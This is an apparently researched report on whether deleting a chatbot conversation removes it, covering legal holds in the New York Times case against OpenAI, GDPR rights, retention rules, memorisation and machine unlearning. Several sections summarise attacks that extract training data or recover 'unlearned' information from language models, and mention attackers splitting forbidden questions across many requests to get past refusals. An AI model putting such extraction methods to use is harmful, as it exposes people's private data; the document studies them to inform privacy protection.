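While the original chat is still in storage, the company may be able to find unlinked copies by searching for the same wording. It can delete any matches and then delete the original. If it deletes the original first, it loses the best means of finding the copies. Masking makes the search less exact, but the remaining details can still identify a copy, since few other chats will mention both a ferritin value of 9 and a vet in Westerholm.

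A company could also plan for deletion when it makes the copy. It could give each copy a random code and keep the list that matches codes to chats in a separate system that reviewers and engineers can't access. When Maria deletes her chat, that system finds the code and removes both the copy and the entry in the list. The drawback is that this is pseudonymisation, so anyone who stole both the list and the copies could trace each copy back to its original chat.

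This affects how far users can rely on a promise about future training. Anthropic says it may keep chats in its training pipelines for up to five years "in a de-identified format". It also says it won't train future models on a chat the user has deleted. To do both, it needs a way to find the de-identified copy of Maria's deleted chat, either through a code that links the two or by comparing their text. Anthropic doesn't say which it uses. If it uses a code, its training copies are pseudonymised, not anonymous.

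OpenAI avoids this difficulty by promising less. Deletion is the only remedy for chats that predate an opt-out, and it can come too late. If OpenAI had de-identified Maria's chat and copied it into a training collection on 20 January, deleting the chat on 1 February wouldn't remove that copy. She can't tell whether this has happened, so it is safest to delete a sensitive chat right after reading the answer. Deletion also doesn't change models that have already been trained.

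Article 11 of the GDPR covers data that a company can't connect to a person. Under its first paragraph, a company that doesn't need to identify people for its purpose needn't keep or collect extra information to identify them just to comply with the regulation. It therefore doesn't have to store everyone's name next to anonymous-looking records so that people can ask for the records to be deleted.

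Under the second paragraph, if Maria makes a request and the company can demonstrate that it can't identify her in the data, it must tell her so where possible. Her right to erasure then doesn't apply unless she supplies additional information that lets the company find her. She could, for example, send the exact sentence she typed and the date. If the company can search its training data for that sentence, it would struggle to argue that it can't find the chat.

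This has limits. Maria has to remember what she wrote, which is difficult once she has deleted it, and the company may reasonably want proof that the chat is hers. Her request also gives the company the sensitive information again. And because the article covers only personal data, the GDPR gives her no right to have the chat erased if the company has truly anonymised it. Companies therefore have a reason to describe their copies as anonymous, so it is reasonable for users to ask how the companies anonymised them.

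### The order to keep deleted chats

Courts can suspend deletion. A legal hold, which is a duty to preserve data for a court case, overrides a company's ordinary deletion rules. The largest known hold on chatbot conversations arose from a copyright dispute that did not involve the users who wrote them.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training their models on millions of its articles. Eight regional newspapers and the Center for Investigative Reporting, a non-profit news organisation, brought similar cases. The publishers also allege that people use ChatGPT to get articles without paying for them, so users' chats became possible evidence.

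The publishers first asked for all chats to be preserved in December 2024, and the court refused to order it in January 2025. On 12 May they tried again, with a letter accusing OpenAI of deleting large batches of chats after events in the lawsuit. The next day Ona Wang, the magistrate judge in charge of disputes over evidence, ordered OpenAI to preserve and set aside all output data that it would otherwise delete. She noted in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) that OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would keep any deleted chats without a court order, and that the number of deleted chats seemed significant.

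The order covered people on ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It also covered developers who used the API without a zero data retention agreement, under which OpenAI never stores prompts or answers. Enterprise and Edu customers were exempt. Under the order, OpenAI kept temporary and deleted chats indefinitely, in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

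Wang (2025) declined to reconsider the order three days after it was issued (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports that at a hearing on 27 May, she assured OpenAI that the order was "not forever" and that the chats wouldn't become public. Someone outside the case tried to join it to defend users' privacy, but the court refused on procedural grounds.

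The publishers guessed that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were more likely to delete the chat afterwards, so they argued that the chats OpenAI kept would make infringement look rarer than it was.

In its formal objection, OpenAI (2025) replied that the publishers had no evidence for this. It said the publishers' examples of copied articles came from paid experts using absurd prompts, including a threat to kill a kitten unless the model completed the text. The Times had conceded that its examples didn't show how an average person uses ChatGPT. OpenAI already held tens of billions of chats that the publishers could sample. It also said the publishers had implicitly admitted that at least 99.994% of the data they wanted preserved was unrelated to their claims.

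OpenAI's argument was especially good for API logs, which the order also covered. OpenAI removed all of these logs after 30 days, so developers couldn't choose individual ones to delete, and nobody could have deleted them to hide anything.

The publishers' theory was plausible but untested, and testing it required keeping only a sample of deleted chats for a while. If 0.006% of chats were relevant, a random sample of a million deleted chats would contain about 60 relevant ones. If people who got around paywalls deleted their chats twice as often as they kept them, the number would be clearly higher. Wang asked for a way to compare deleted and retained chats and endorsed OpenAI's proposal for one at the May hearing, but she left the full order in force.

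OpenAI then appealed to Sidney Stein, the district judge overseeing the case. On 26 June he rejected its objection, calling it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*, from the news aggregator Briefly, adds that he cited OpenAI's user agreement, which allowed it to keep data for legal processes. Most privacy policies contain such a clause, though few users will have thought about it when they delete a chat.

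The two sides eventually agreed to end OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted data. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which Wang signed on 9 October, ended that duty as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, notes that it must also keep data from accounts that the Times has flagged.

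On 22 October OpenAI said it still held a limited set of data from April to September 2025 and hadn't given it to anyone. The set starts in April, probably because chats people deleted in the second half of that month were still waiting for removal when the order arrived in May. OpenAI no longer had to keep chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. If Maria deleted her question in Germany in June 2025, OpenAI was free to erase it in the autumn, while the same question from a vet in Ohio could remain in storage.

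### The demand for 20 million chats

The publishers also wanted to read chats, and first demanded 1.4 billion of them. The two sides ended up arguing over a random sample of 20 million. The sample comes from consumer conversations between December 2022 and November 2024, though people often confuse it with the deleted chats from 2025. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) says the sample contains nothing from business, education or API customers.

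The sample contained only a small share of the tens of billions of chats OpenAI held, but it may have included chats from many people. If the total was 20 billion, each chat had a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection, and someone with 500 chats from that period had a 39% chance of having at least one selected.

On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample. OpenAI had offered to search it for text from the publishers' articles and turn over only the matches, or to provide general statistics on how people used ChatGPT. It argued that nearly all of the 20 million chats were irrelevant to the case. If the 0.006% figure applied here too, about 1,200 would be relevant.

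Wang took a wider view of relevance. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, a rule in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission, depending partly on whether the copy harms the market for the original. Chats with no trace of a news article can be relevant to this because they show what else people use ChatGPT for. Estimating what share of users replace newspapers with ChatGPT requires chats both with and without such traces. Still, the statistics OpenAI offered might have answered much of this question without strangers reading users' messages, if the publishers had been able to check how OpenAI produced them.

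OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, and on 2 December she refused. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), she said the company hadn't shown how its users' privacy was at risk when the chats were de-identified and a protective order limited their use. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the reduction from tens of billions of chats to 20 million as another safeguard she relied on.

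Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. He found that OpenAI had cited no case law requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome method (Belanger, 2026, *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*). OpenAI says it has since complied. The publishers' outside lawyers and their technical consultants can search the chats but can't copy or print anything that isn't directly relevant.

The protective order probably protects users more than the de-identification does. Some of the 20 million chats must contain combinations of facts like Maria's, but a lawyer who tried to identify someone from them would risk serious penalties. Reducing the number of chats exposes fewer people but doesn't protect those who remain in the sample.

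The publishers' own complaint is that the masking hid the names of newspapers and reporters and made the chats hard to search, according to *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*, a summary by the aggregator Particle.news. If so, the software did not reliably distinguish reporters' bylines from the names of private people.

Both judges knew that Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, had been more willing to produce users' chats. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that Wang and the Times relied on Anthropic's agreement to produce five million of its users' conversations in another case. OpenAI objects that one company's choice shouldn't bind another. That is a fair legal point, but once one company has handed over its users' chats, others will find it harder to argue that doing so is unthinkable.

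In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, University of Vermont lecturer Ryan Kriger blames OpenAI for having so much data to hand over. He argues that a company that cared about privacy wouldn't collect it all, or would keep it only as long as it needed to. That is a little harsh, because many people want their old chats, but Google's 18-month default shows that a company can offer a history without keeping everything forever. With such a default, most chats from the first 17 months of the sample period would normally have expired by November 2025, though the lawsuit might have required OpenAI to keep some of them.

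### Where the case stands

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million chats. They date from before OpenAI added a filter that stops ChatGPT from repeating protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes them as anonymous and "recently discovered". The two sides were to discuss privacy safeguards for the chats in a confidential meeting. The batch was more than four times as large as the one OpenAI had resisted producing for months, but it attracted much less public attention.

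The publishers also want the court to punish OpenAI for deleting chats. They allege that it destroyed about a third of all user conversations from the month after the Times sued, and that it later had two spikes in mass deletion. Belanger reports that OpenAI attributed the spikes to technical problems, and the company has said under oath that it deleted nothing in response to the lawsuit. The publishers point out that Microsoft managed to preserve its Copilot chats. Microsoft has agreed to share 8.1 million of them.

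Wang put off a decision on penalties in March. On 9 July the publishers filed a new motion accusing OpenAI of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's answers for their articles (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). A lawyer for the Daily News told the Associated Press that OpenAI had been "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). If OpenAI could search for the articles all along, its privacy argument would also be weaker, because it could have found the relevant chats much earlier without exposing the others.

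Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that by 2 November 2026 both sides were waiting for a ruling on whether the judge can decide fair use without a trial. The publishers claim rights in 10.8 million works.

If OpenAI deletes chats as it promised its users, its opponents in the dispute may accuse it of destroying evidence, but if it keeps them, it breaks that promise and has more to hand over. A chatbot company that stores less from the start largely avoids both problems, which may be why the case hardly affected OpenAI's business customers with zero data retention.

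### Police and government demands

Governments can also request chats. Google says it processes Gemini data to meet legal requests from authorities, and the other companies make similar exceptions. In the US, police generally need a search warrant for the content of someone's messages, but a subpoena may be enough for account details such as a name and IP address.

Deletion helps only if the company finishes it before the request arrives. US law also lets police tell a company to preserve existing records for 90 days while they apply for a warrant, and to renew this for another 90. If Maria lived in Ohio and deleted her chat on 1 February 2027, and police sent a preservation request on 20 February, the company would have to keep any copy it still held until at least 21 May. The chat would be gone from her history, and she would see no sign that a copy remained.

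OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024 and disclosed information from 132 accounts, according to its transparency report. These figures are two years old, and the current ones are probably higher because ChatGPT has grown a great deal since. Google publishes combined counts for all its services, which don't show how often police asked for Gemini chats.

Even if OpenAI's figure had grown a hundredfold, government requests would have reached far fewer people than the single sample in the Times case. But a police request is more serious for the person concerned because it usually starts with a name or an account, while lawyers looking for copied articles don't care who Maria is.

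### Anthropic's rule for its most capable models

Some businesses pay for an arrangement in which the AI company stores nothing after it answers. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew this option for its strongest models. Its new rule required it to keep prompts and answers for 30 days when customers used Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5 or any later model it designates as "covered", on every platform that offered them.

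Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping one gets through, and each may look harmless alone. To spot the pattern, the company has to store the requests long enough to compare them. Anthropic says that its staff can't read stored conversations by default, that only a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and that a log they can't alter records each access.

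Banks, hospitals and law firms objected to the data retention requirement, and Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models. Anthropic dropped the requirement in September after talking to more than 100 business customers. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes the replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026, and eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention until it is ready. OpenAI had announced a system with a similar purpose in August.

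Consumers didn't get this choice, and Anthropic says the June rule leaves personal plans unaffected because it already stored their chats. But the policy still affects someone who deletes a chat soon after writing it. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the 30-day minimum also applies in the Claude apps, and Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic offers there, is a covered model. Anthropic ordinarily promises to delete a chat "within 30 days", so it could remove one after two days, but with a covered model it apparently can't do so before the 30 days are up.

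For Maria the difference is a few weeks at most, but the contrast with business customers is larger. In June, Anthropic considered the security argument strong enough to refuse hospitals zero retention, but by September it had found a way to monitor misuse without holding their data. It might be harder to offer this to millions of individuals, who don't have their own cloud storage and whom the company can't vet in the same way. Individuals also have less bargaining power because they have no large contract to cancel.

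### Shared links in search engines

A user can also create a copy that the company's delete button doesn't remove. ChatGPT lets people share a conversation through a web link. In 2025 the sharing window included an option to make the chat discoverable in web searches, and search engines added many of these pages to their results. The 404 Media podcast episode *Google Is Exposing Peoples' ChatGPT Secrets* discusses nearly 100,000 conversations that Google had indexed, some of them sensitive.

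These users had chosen to share their chats, and the option mentioned searches. But someone who sends a link to a friend expects only the friend to read it, and many people tick boxes without considering that strangers might read the chat. OpenAI removed the option that summer and worked with search engines to remove the pages from their results.

By then, other people could have saved the pages. If Maria had shared her chat with her sister and a researcher or advertiser had downloaded it, neither OpenAI nor Google could delete that copy.

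Anyone who has shared a chat should delete the link as well as the conversation. Gemini lists a user's shared chats under "Your public links", separately from the chat history. If a shared page still appears in search results after the user deletes the link, the user can ask the search engine to remove it. This makes the page harder to find but doesn't erase copies on other websites.

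## Can a trained model forget a conversation?

A company can leave a deleted conversation out of its next model, but the only sure way to remove it from a finished model is to train that model again without it. In tests, methods that avoid full retraining have often hidden information instead of removing it. A chat that a model saw only once has probably left little to recover, though the best evidence for this comes from invented data rather than real users' chats.

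### How one chat changes the weights

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its answers. Suppose Maria Keller's question about her ferritin and the chatbot's reply become a training example. For each position in the reply, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token, then shifts each weight slightly to make that token more likely.

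Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a study from OpenAI, give the error score, or loss, that this kind of training on chats reduces:

L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here x is Maria's message together with the system's instructions, y_t is a token of the reply, and y_<t is the part of the reply before it. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss; at 0.9, it adds 0.11. Maria's words influence the update because the model uses them to predict the reply, but they don't count towards the loss, so training doesn't reward the model for reproducing them.

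One chat usually has a small effect on the model. In one of the OpenAI experiments, training covered 10,003 examples in 313 steps, so each step combined the effects of about 32 examples.

Deleting the chat after training doesn't change the model's weights. The company can't simply subtract Maria's contribution either, because her chat shifted the weights that every later training step started from, and each of those steps would have gone slightly differently without it.

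### Patterns and passages

Most of what a model learns from chats is general. If thousands of people mention low ferritin and tiredness together, the model learns the connection with or without Maria's chat. A model has memorised a text if it can reproduce something it could only have got from that text, such as the ferritin level of the only vet in Westerholm. Removing her chat should remove that detail but needn't affect the connection between iron and tiredness.

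Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in training, and larger models are more likely to memorise text than smaller ones. Longer prompts also help to extract memorised text, as *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research. Fine-tuning can increase memorisation by repeating a small set of examples near the end of training, and it can also bring out text that the model memorised much earlier.

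To measure memorisation, researchers plant canaries, unique random texts such as "Maria's code is 4831". They then check where the true code ranks when the model scores every possible code by its likelihood. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced this measure, called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary)

With one million candidates and the true code ranked first, exposure is log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 19.9 bits, the highest possible score for that many candidates. If the code ranked 1,000th, it would score about 10 bits. If it ranked 500,000th, it would score 1 bit, which is typical of a model that has learned nothing. Each additional bit means the code's rank has halved.

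A high exposure doesn't mean the model will reveal the code to anyone who asks. The true code can be the most likely of a million possible codes while the model is even more likely to write something that isn't a code. Researchers therefore also test whether they can get the model to write out the true code.

### What researchers have extracted

*The Secret Sharer* used canaries, or planted secrets, to test Smart Compose, Google's tool for suggesting the rest of a sentence in an email. Later work did not use planted secrets. Pesch's *AI hot mess* lists successful extractions from GPT-2 in 2021 and 2022, from several larger models in 2023, and from GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude in 2025. The recovered texts included program code, copyrighted writing and people's contact details.

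Chatbots are harder to attack than the raw models they are built on because their later training teaches them to answer questions rather than continue a text. In 2023, however, researchers got ChatGPT to output training data by asking it to repeat a single word forever. Fine-tuning can also extract training data. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) shows pieces of New York Times articles that a researcher extracted from ChatGPT after fine-tuning it through OpenAI's public API. The new training data only brought out what the model had already memorised.

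Unlike private chats, news articles and books circulate on the web in many copies. These results show that current models can store long passages, but not that they store a passage that appeared only once in their training data.

### One chat, seen once

The OpenAI study comes closest to Maria's situation. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned several downloadable models on chat tasks, such as rewriting an email or sorting a bank customer's question. Some examples contained a random code in the reply. The researchers varied how often and when each example appeared, and whether the user's message also contained the code. They then removed the code from the message and measured exposure.

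| Model and comparison | Median exposure | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, 8 appearances early in training | 3.26 | 13.29 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 8 appearances late in training | 6.80 | 13.29 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, code visible in the message, 64 appearances | Below 1.2 | 13.29 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, code missing from the message, 16 appearances | 13.29 | 13.29 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, code missing, 1 appearance | 4.11 | 14.29 |
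| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same, with other canaries repeated 8 and 16 times | 6.99 | 14.29 |

Whether the message contained the code made the biggest difference. When it did, the model learned to copy the code from the message and hardly associated it with the rest of the example, even after 64 repetitions. Otherwise, the model could produce the code only by memorising it.

This mostly helps Maria. If the chatbot replied, "A ferritin of 9 is low, Maria", both details came from her message, so training on the exchange should teach the model mainly to copy. But a company that masks chats before training could accidentally remove this protection. If the filter masked "Maria Keller" in her question but missed "Ms Keller" in the reply, the model would have to produce a name it couldn't copy. Schwarzschild and colleagues built their most easily memorised examples this way, masking the secret in the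 message and leaving it in the reply. They didn't test real filtering errors, but a company would be wise to check that its filter masks the same details in both messages and replies.

A code that appears only once in the training data can still leave a trace in the model. An exposure of 4.11 puts the true code at about 1,160th among 20,000 candidates, and 6.99 puts it at about 157th. Both ranks are clearly better than chance, but someone looking for the code would still have to try many wrong ones. The second figure also shows that the risk to one record depends on what else is in the training data, which no user can know.

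The effect of timing is just as hard to predict. Examples seen late in training left stronger traces than early ones when the size of each training step stayed constant. When the steps shrank towards the end, as they do in many training runs, late examples left much weaker traces in GPT-OSS-20B than early ones did.

The chance that a stranger could extract one ordinary chat from the model therefore seems very low. It rises if the same details recur, which may happen without the user noticing. Maria may paste an email signature with her name, address and phone number into fifty chats, or upload several lab reports with the same patient number. Deleting one of those chats would leave the same details in the others.

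This conclusion has weak points. Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that random codes may not behave like facts about a person, and that better prompts might extract more than theirs did. They also studied only one stage of training, while Anthropic says it may use the same material at more than one. In pre-training, the long first stage, a model learns to predict all of a text, so if a company used chats there, Maria's own words would also count towards the loss.

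### Retraining and sharding

Retraining the model from scratch without the chat is the standard by which researchers judge every other method. Doing this for each request would be far too expensive, since training a leading model takes months and enormous computing power. In practice, a company waits until it trains its next model and leaves the deleted chat out of the training data. This works if the new model is trained from scratch. If it starts from the old model's weights or is trained on the old model's answers, some of the chat's influence could carry over.

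Sharded training, which Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in 2021, reduces the computation needed for retraining. The company divides its data into, say, 20 equal shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the 20 models' answers. If Maria's chats are all in shard 7, the company retrains only that shard's model without them, using about 5% of the data. The company never trained the other 19 models on her chats, so the removal is complete.

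The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. Twenty requests from users in random shards would affect about 13 of the 20 models, and a hundred would affect nearly all of them. A large chatbot company could easily receive that many in a minute. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which seriously handicaps a language model, and all 20 have to run to answer a question. Sharding suits smaller systems with few deletions, such as a model that a hospital trains to sort letters.

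### Approximate unlearning and filters

Machine unlearning usually means changing the finished model so that it behaves roughly as if it had never seen certain data. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the unwanted text less likely. On its own this can damage the model's other abilities, so most methods also train on a sample of data that the model should keep. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, describe the common form as maximising

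(average loss on the data to forget) + λ × (a score for preserving behaviour on the data to keep)

where λ sets how much weight preservation gets. The method is cheap, and early work found little harm to the model's general performance. The survey *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (2025) adds a less obvious cost, citing research which suggests that unlearning one person's data can weaken other people's privacy. A record that was inconspicuous among similar ones may stand out once they are gone.

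A company can filter a model's answers without changing its weights. It can instruct the model not to discuss something, or have a second program check each answer and block prohibited material, as OpenAI does with protected books and articles. A filter takes effect immediately and may be enough to stop a chatbot from repeating a false story about someone. But to block Maria's details, the company has to store them in the filter. A rule against the name "Maria Keller" would also affect every other Maria Keller. And anyone who obtained the weights could run the model without the filter.

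### Recovering what a model was supposed to forget

Hu and colleagues tested five unlearning methods on data about 400 invented people. They gave each person a year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, and trained a model until it could reproduce these details. They then used each method to remove some of the details.

After one version of gradient ascent, postcodes could still be recovered, even though the model typically produced nonsense when asked for one directly. The researchers recovered up to 97% of the "forgotten" postcodes by limiting the model's choice to letters and digits and picking the least likely character at each position. This worked because the unlearning had made the correct characters the least likely ones.

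A ChatGPT user couldn't do this, because it requires the model's probabilities for all the candidate characters. Other attacks need less access. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) recovered supposedly unlearned knowledge by changing only the prompt to emphasise certain keywords. This worked about twice as well as sampling many different answers.

Information removed from a model can also return by accident. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that further fine-tuning on harmless data can restore it, even when that data contains none of the forgotten examples, and attributed much of the problem to similar sentence structure. A company that removed Maria's details in March could therefore restore them in June with an ordinary update, so it would have to repeat its tests after every change to the model.

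A model may still contain information that it no longer gives in its answers. According to *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026), simple calculations on a model's internal states can reveal information about the forgotten data. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) found that after researchers removed one example from a language model, it still gave largely correct answers to questions about similar ones. If Maria had asked about her ferritin three times in different words, unlearning one chat might achieve very little.

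These experiments test whether a method can remove something that a model certainly knows, and Hu and colleagues made sure that their model knew the information. The results show that a model's refusal or failure to answer is poor evidence that the information is gone. They don't show that 97% of users' postcodes are recoverable from Claude or ChatGPT.

### What companies say they do

Companies mostly describe ways to prevent memorisation. OpenAI masks personal details before training. Anthropic says it may remove repeated passages and randomise certain sequences, which can make a model less likely to reproduce its training data. Research on repetition provides good support for removing repeats, though identical passages are easier to remove than the same fact in different words.

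Anthropic promises much less for models it has already trained. It accepts requests to delete training data and says it makes all reasonable efforts to respond, but it also says that deletion rights are limited and the process is complex, and it may decline requests where the law allows. It doesn't mention unlearning or retraining an existing model as a remedy, which leaves only its promise about future training runs.

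Differential privacy could make removal less necessary by limiting how much each training example affects the model's weights. But stronger protection makes the model less useful, just as it made Urania's summaries less useful.

### Does a model contain personal data?

European authorities have disagreed since 2024 about whether a trained model contains personal data. If a model contains Maria's data, her right to erasure may extend to the model itself. Otherwise, she can only demand the deletion of her chats, the training files and any answers about her.

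*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), from the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, makes the fullest case that a language model doesn't store personal data. A model breaks text into tokens, so the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training stores mathematical relationships between tokens, not the sentences about her. The Hamburg authority argued that these relationships don't refer to a particular person the way a car's identification number does. It accepted that attacks sometimes extract training data, but thought they took disproportionate effort and might be illegal. On this view, rights to access and erasure would apply to a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not to its model.

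PPC Land reports that researchers have replied that the format in which a model encodes information is irrelevant. Their argument is persuasive, but only for information that someone can get back out. A compressed photograph is still a photograph of someone, even though it contains no recognisable face until software opens it. A model, however, retains very little of most of its training data.

In December 2024 the EDPB (2024) took a middle position in its Opinion 28/2024. It said that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, so regulators can't treat every model as anonymous. They have to decide case by case. A model meets the usual standard for anonymous data only if, with means reasonably likely to be used, the likelihood of two things is insignificant for every person in the training data:

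- that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model
- that someone could obtain them through queries, whether deliberately or by accident

Regulators should look at the choice of training data, filtering, differential privacy and the results of attacks. They should test a model that anyone can download more strictly than one that only a company's staff can use. Passing a test shows only that the model resists the attacks in that test. If the company's documents don't let the regulator confirm that the safeguards work, the company may have broken its duty to demonstrate compliance.

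A model that can repeat one person's phone number fails this standard. But that wouldn't prove the model contains anything about Maria, and she would still have to show where her data are.

The Hamburg commissioner has apparently given up the view that models contain no personal data. Pesch, a law professor, heard this from two people who attended a hearing at the Higher Regional Court of Cologne on 22 May 2025, where a consumer group was trying to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. One of them was involved on the consumer group's side, and the official minutes don't record what the commissioner said. The court allowed the training the next day. In August another German court rejected a similar application because it wasn't urgent.

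Copyright rulings have dealt more directly with what models contain. In November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich ruled for GEMA, the German music rights society, against OpenAI, finding that song lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in OpenAI's models (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). The court compared the models to mp3 files, which also store a simplified version of a work, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?*. The firm expects this reasoning to affect data protection law. In July 2026 the same court ruled that an AI music model from Suno infringes copyright by memorising songs. Neither dispute is over, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026).

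An English court reached the opposite result in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. The court held that the finished model "does not store any of those works". Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) compares the two rulings and quotes the English judge's finding that there was no evidence of memorisation. The courts may have differed largely because of the evidence, since the Munich court could compare the lyrics with the chatbot's output.

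The EU's highest court may not settle the matter soon. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the court on 3 November to reject the questions about training in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. The court doesn't have to follow this advice.

The copyright rulings make it harder to argue that a set of weights can never contain a text, but they give Maria limited help. The lyrics in the Munich case were famous and appear on many websites, and the court had examples of the model reproducing them. Maria would need similar evidence about a sentence that the model may have seen only once.

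### Orders to delete whole models

American regulators have sometimes avoided the difficulty of removing individual records by making companies delete the entire model. In January 2021, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced such a settlement with Everalbum, the maker of the photo storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, despite promising to delete them. Everalbum had to delete those photos, along with the face recognition models and algorithms it had developed using its customers' photos and videos.

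In March 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case about Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The government alleged that WW had collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent and kept it indefinitely unless a parent asked for deletion. WW agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any models or algorithms built with it. In 2023 Ring, Amazon's doorbell company, similarly agreed to destroy models derived from customers' videos that it had reviewed unlawfully.

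These orders reliably remove the data's influence, which unlearning can't yet do, and they stop a company from profiting from data it should have deleted. But they involved fairly specialised products. Deleting the model behind a general chatbot would affect many millions of people and destroy an investment that may run to billions of dollars, so a regulator would need a very strong case. The EDPB's opinion also allows European regulators to order a model erased, but only if that is proportionate.

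The American orders also depended on alleged deception or unlawful data collection. If a company trained on Maria's chat in January, as its terms allowed, and she deleted the chat in February, the FTC would have no comparable reason to act against the finished model.

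## How can users and outsiders check that the controls work?

A user can check whether a company saved a setting, which chats it still links to the account, and what the browser sends to other companies. It is much harder to find out whether a company trained on a chat, or erased a copy that no longer carries the account identifier, because the evidence is on the company's servers. Most tests can catch a company breaking a promise, but passing them is only weak evidence that the company keeps its promises.

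### Reading back the settings

The quickest check, which takes a minute, is to compare the setting on two devices. If a user turns off training in ChatGPT on a phone, it should also be off on their laptop, because OpenAI applies the choice to the whole account while the user is signed in. If it is still on, the user may be signed in to a different account, or the app may not have saved the change. Users also need to check the separate settings for voice and Codex, and every browser in which they use ChatGPT signed out.

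If training is off everywhere, OpenAI has recorded her choice. But she can't see whether the programs that assemble the training data apply it. A dated screenshot is still worth keeping because it would help her show what she had chosen if the setting later changed.

### Exporting the data before and after deletion

An export tests deletion more directly. Maria requests a copy of her data, finds the ferritin chat in it, and deletes the chat. After the company's deletion period has passed, she requests another copy to see whether the chat is gone. On personal ChatGPT plans she can request exports in the settings or through OpenAI's privacy portal. On most business plans she has to ask the workspace owner. She should make the first export before deleting anything because, according to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, an export can't bring back a deleted chat. The first export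 also puts a new copy of her blood test on her laptop.

If the chat is still in the second export, the deletion has failed in a place the company searches to produce exports. The user can prove this with the two export files.

If the chat is missing, she has learned less, because the company may still hold copies that the export leaves out. A company normally finds the data for an export by looking up the account identifier. Suppose it held three copies of her chat in March: one in her history, one in a de-identified training collection and one in a file for reviewers. The first export would contain only the copy from her history, and the second would contain none, whether or not the other two copies still existed. The chat may also drop out of exports as soon as the app marks it as deleted, weeks before the company erases it from main storage and backups.

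### Making a formal access request

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to more than their chat history. A company must tell them why it processes their data, who receives the data, how long it plans to keep them and where it got them, and must provide a copy. Maria could ask whether a reviewer read her chat, whether a classifier flagged it, whether it went into a training collection and which contractors received it. Users typically can't assess who may access their conversations or under what safeguards, according to Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*

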